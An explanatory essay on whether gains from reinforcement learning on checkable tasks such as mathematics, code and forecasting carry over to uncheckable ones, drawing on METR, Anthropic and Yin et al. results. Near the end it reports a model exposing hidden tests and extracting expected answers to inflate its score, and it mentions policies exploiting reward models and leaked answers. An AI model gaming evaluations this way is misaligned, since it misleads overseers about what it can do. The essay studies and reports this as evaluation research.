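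### Pretraining as the next mathematics

Pre-training has a much better metric. A developer can set aside some text and measure how well a model predicts it, usually with log-perplexity, the average of −log(the probability the model gives to the token that comes next). Lower is better. The score is computed automatically, it varies by degree rather than being pass or fail, and every token contributes to it.

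In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published this score for the company's models and proposed it as a common measure for the industry. Pachocki also suggested that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

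The recent trend fits the suggestion. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The curve doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's own research and how much from larger runs or from people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself says it has little held-out data.

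Training research differs from mathematics in two ways. Lean's check of a proof is final, whereas a training idea that works in a half-hour run may fail in a run that takes months, and only the large run can settle it. Researchers therefore have to judge which small results deserve a large test. The score also leaves out most of what happens after pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

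Patel became much more optimistic during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. This is compatible with the argument from June, because training runs are among the few experiments a developer can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point.

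### Forecasting events that have already happened

Forecasts are easy to check once the event is over. A developer can take an already resolved question, such as whether a central bank would raise interest rates in March, and give the model only what people knew in February. The developer then checks the model's forecast against the recorded outcome. The model can attempt the question any number of times from the same starting point, because its forecasts can't affect what happened.

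A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. For events that happen 70% of the time, always forecasting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 0.5 and 0.30 for forecasting 1. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving their honest probabilities.

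GRPO can break this property. Suppose half of a group's forecasts are 0.6 and half are 0.8, for events that happen 70% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.8 forecasts a weight of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Their average weight is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the policy towards overconfidence. Without the division, the weights are +0.06 and −0.14, and the average is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, which is correct because 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.7. Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division, is therefore better suited to forecasting.

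More attempts at a question can't remove the luck in its outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every attempt is scored against the same misleading outcome, and the forecast most confident that the event would happen gets the highest reward. Only more resolved questions about separate events can average out this luck, because a thousand questions about one election mostly depend on the same result.

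The greatest danger is that the answer leaks. A model trained on text written after March may have learned what the bank did. A search tool can return an article that its publisher updated later. Even the question can give the answer away, because someone who writes questions from old news is more likely to ask whether a minister would resign if the minister did resign. If a model averages 0.21 on questions without leaks and 0 on leaked ones, where lower is better, a set with 20% leaks gives it an average of 0.168, which makes it look like a better forecaster. Leaks do more harm in training, because the policy gets more reward for finding them than for weighing evidence.

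The safest questions are those resolved after the model's training data end, paired with a fixed set of documents saved before the outcome. The supply of such questions is small. If the data ended six months ago, only six months of events are available, and each new model trained on more recent text makes some old questions unusable. A final test on questions that are still open avoids leaks entirely but requires waiting for the outcomes.

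Resolved questions also can't teach a model everything Patel wants it to learn about elections. The record shows who won, so a model can practise predicting winners, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the losing candidate had given a different speech.

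## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks

Developers can't rerun an election thousands of times to train a model to advise campaigns. The model might still give good advice if the skills it learned from mathematics and programming carried over. If such transfer is strong, developers need cheap verification only in some fields; otherwise, every field needs its own verifier or an expensive substitute.

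Transfer can be quite inefficient and still cost less than training directly on the uncheckable task. In the forum thread *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one commenter guesses that a model needs 3 to 10 times as many samples if it practises on a checkable task instead of a closely related uncheckable one, such as solving olympiad problems instead of judging which of two proofs is clearer. At the prices used earlier, a correct example costs 8.4 cents with a cheap check and about $200 with a specialist. Replacing each specialist-checked example with ten cheap ones would cost 84 cents, and transfer would remain cheaper until the ratio reached about 2,400. But this assumes that more practice on the checkable task keeps improving the other one. If the improvement stops at some level, buying more cheap examples won't help.

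### The bet on broad training

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the AI companies' plan. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments, betting that this variety will produce general abilities, such as working on an ambiguous problem for weeks despite errors and setbacks. A model with those abilities could learn about a political campaign while working on it, within one long session, and wouldn't need to practise politics in advance. Supporters of the plan are willing to use far more training examples than a person would need, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

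Gains on checkable tasks could plausibly carry over to other tasks because some useful habits aren't specific to any subject. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded mainly for correct final answers, and it learned to go back over its steps and try other approaches. The same habits help a lawyer drafting a brief.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. On the most open-ended programming tasks its staff gave Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code, but by the time of the article they thought it was about as good.

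Anthropic also tested research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, the percentages can be used to compare models with one another but not with people.

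These figures show that models are improving at loosely specified work, but not that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement. Direct training on similar work, with rubrics and model judges, would produce the same rise. Claude also judged the results in both measurements. Some of the open-ended tasks also had results that were easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but people could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

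### Reasons to expect a lower curve

Toby Ord guesses in reply that tasks without an easy check follow a lower curve. This could mean that performance on these tasks improves just as fast from a lower starting point, and so reaches any given level some years later. It could also mean that performance improves more slowly, and the gap would keep widening. Each field would need its own verifier in the long run only in the second case.

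The guess gets some support from how little information a machine check returns for each token, which Ord discusses further in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. So little information can't teach a model much new about law or politics. But the argument only limits how much a model learns from each attempt. What it learns could still apply to other tasks, because one bit can reinforce a general habit as easily as a narrow trick.

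Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers AI companies' expectations from what they buy. A supply chain now sells them environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having the model relearn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers but not for most skills, which depend on a particular company or laboratory. A biologist Patel met has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. A developer could easily train a model for that, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training program for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

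The purchases are weak evidence, because a company that expected each environment to help only a little with other tasks would also buy thousands of them. Patel's other clue is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may get worse on longer ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, but admits that this may be reading too much into it. A long task can also be as easy to check as a short one, so we can learn little about verification from the remark.

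*AI in 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, finds the same pattern in that year's models. They improved at some of the things developers had optimized them for, such as programming and vision, but not hugely at everything else.

Patel's own forecast for 2027 needs only limited transfer, because training on checkable tasks would only have to make a model competent enough to start real work. After the model had worked for a week, the user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a slow and noisy form of verification. If the verdict was good, the developer would train the original model to match the predictions of the copy that has the whole week in its context. The work would not have to be checked automatically, but the model would have to draw the right lessons from its week.

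### Training on mathematics or on chat

Mathematics training and chat training usually differ in both the prompts and the reward, so ordinary comparisons between them can't isolate transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes, always with the same optimizer. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests.

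Some runs used a verifier with access to the reference answer, which was a set of rules for mathematics and a small language model for the other subjects. Other runs used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had no access to reference answers. The two chat scores in the table measure how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval's score also corrects for answer length.

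| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
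| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Performance in mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts regardless of the prompts and reward used in training. Training on chat worked almost as well as training on mathematics for MATH-500 and fell behind mainly on the harder AIME problems. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

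Chat scores depended on both the prompts and the reward. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways readers care about. With questions from many subjects, the same change added 12.7 points, and using chat prompts instead of those questions added another 13.4.

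More checkable data didn't close this gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model built from the same base, was trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as in these runs. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, no better than the runs with 5,000 prompts. This counts against the guess that 3 to 10 times as many samples can make up for indirect practice, at least for chat. With the reward model, going from 1,000 to 5,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.8 to 61.2, although the run with more prompts also had four times as many training steps.

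Dividing the gain from indirect training by the gain from direct training gives a rough measure of transfer. Mathematics training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, and chat training with the reward model raised it by 56.9, so by this measure 45% of the gain carried over. Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs on two other models, and the same calculation gives the following shares.

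| Starting model | Mathematics to AlpacaEval | Mathematics to Arena-Hard | Chat to MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% | 113% |

Llama's small gains suggest that much of the apparent transfer from mathematics to chat comes from learning basic assistant behavior, such as answering a question and then stopping, which raises chat scores a great deal. The two Qwen models had not yet learned to act as assistants. Before mathematics training, a quarter of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% afterward. Llama had already learned to answer and stop, and mathematics training added only 2.5 points to its score on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. However, its MATH-500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so it also had less improvement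 to carry over.

### Whether a verifier is necessary

The chat runs show that a model can improve at mathematics without an answer key, but they don't show that it can improve without any check. The reward model is itself a verifier, since it scores every attempt. It contains information from a large set of human preferences, and Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to recognize correct reasoning from them. The chat prompts also included some mathematics (4.4%, or about 220 prompts) and a good deal of computing (24%).

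Almost any reasonable reward might also have produced these gains. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the model had already gained 4.8 of the eventual 7.6 points on MATH-500. Such quick improvement suggests that training brought out ability the model already had. Qwen models have sometimes improved even with random rewards, and Yin and colleagues ran no random-reward control.

Each run was also short, with about 61,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. AIME scores rose by at most 7 points in the 4-billion-parameter runs, while R1-Zero, a far larger model, gained 62. Policies tend to exploit reward models over long runs, so 60 training steps are too few to show whether a reward model could replace the answer key throughout a run as long as R1-Zero's.

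The chat scores are uncertain because language models, rather than people, judged the answers. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training and from 29.9 to 8.9 for mathematics training. Chat training still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. Answering a single chat request is also a much smaller task than running a campaign or choosing a research project.

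A developer with a usable reward for both kinds of task can train on both instead of relying on transfer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH-500, the best result of any run at that size, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The order matters, because training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

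### How fast different fields improve

Evidence about larger models comes mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models have a horizon of about a working week, and the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

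METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields using models released up to early 2025. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a fiftyfold gap is a lag of about two years. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months.

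Both versions of a lower curve therefore occur, but ease of checking doesn't explain either. Computer use is easy to check, and its progress is probably slow for other reasons, such as the difficulty of repeating attempts. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. Self-driving relies on a different kind of system.

METR's original study came closer to the question by rating how messy each task was. A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes 16 sources of mess, including mistakes that can't be undone and success that is hard to measure. Models did worse on messy tasks than on neat ones but improved at a similar rate on both, which supports Anthropic's claim of a shared curve. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the tasks used to measure time horizons have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate,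 so even the messy ones were checkable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests to work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that verdict to verifiable tasks.

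Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

### Code that passes tests and code that people would use

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because automated tests can check a code change and the project's maintainers can also decide whether they would accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, approved only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scored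 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 points lower than with the automatic tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some of the rejected patches had bugs or broke other code, while others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

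Maintainers' scores also rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. Improvements in code quality can also come after improvements in test scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly on quality.

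The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, includes maintainers' standards in its grading. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that a solution passes only if it meets every criterion whose failure would lead a maintainer to block the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October 2026 version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and all other solutions receive a weighted score.

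Cognition contrasts its FrontierCode 2.0 tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that specifies exactly which functions to write, which unusual inputs to handle and how much faster the result must be. The FrontierCode tasks specify less. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
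|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. In the table, models with similar scores on the older version can differ widely on the newer one. The unstated requirements may explain these differences, but the reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code, and larger tasks are harder in other ways. There are no scores for human programmers, so it's unclear how far 49.1% is from good professional work. The standard may be higher than what projects accept in practice, because in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

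Making this kind of quality checkable is expensive. Each FrontierCode task took its maintainer more than 40 hours. At $100 an hour, that is over $4,000 per task, or more than $150 per attempt if the grading criteria served 26 attempts. A developer can afford this for a benchmark, but hardly for tens of thousands of training tasks. Strong transfer from cheaper tasks would therefore be valuable even within programming.

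### Progress that is easier to measure

The apparent gap in progress between checkable and uncheckable tasks may partly reflect how people measure it. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. It adds that people may design benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Steady progress in a field without a benchmark barely shows up in the data.

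Noisy judges also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of good work and 20% of bad work, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. If a model's true success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the share they accept rises only from 30% to 50%, half the true improvement. METR's study of patches shows this effect. The models' scores from maintainers were 35 points below their test scores and rose 15.5 points a year more slowly. Adjusting for the rejected human patches reduced both differences by about a third.

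A pass mark can hide all progress below it. If an evaluation design passes only when METR's staff find it useful, a model that writes nonsense and one that nearly succeeds both score zero.

Automatic scores can overstate a model's ability when it cheats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exposed hidden tests or extracted information about the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

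A better comparison would score the same work by both automatic checks and human judgment, as METR did with patches. Any task that allows both could be used. For instance, a program can check a proof written in Lean, and mathematicians can rate how clear and useful it is. Reviewers would give graded scores to unlabelled work by people and by several generations of models, all in one sitting so that their standards couldn't shift between generations. Two reviewers would score some of the same work to measure how much they disagree.

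Even that would show only whether the two kinds of score rise together, not whether training on checkable tasks raises both. To test transfer, a developer would have to combine this scoring with Yin and colleagues' design. The developer would take copies of one large model that already follows instructions well, train them on increasing amounts of checkable work, and train one more copy directly on the reviewers' ratings. If the reviewers' scores kept rising with the amount of checkable work, the companies' bet would be sound. If they levelled off well below those of the directly trained copy, as the AlpacaEval scores did, more checkable tasks wouldn't be enough.
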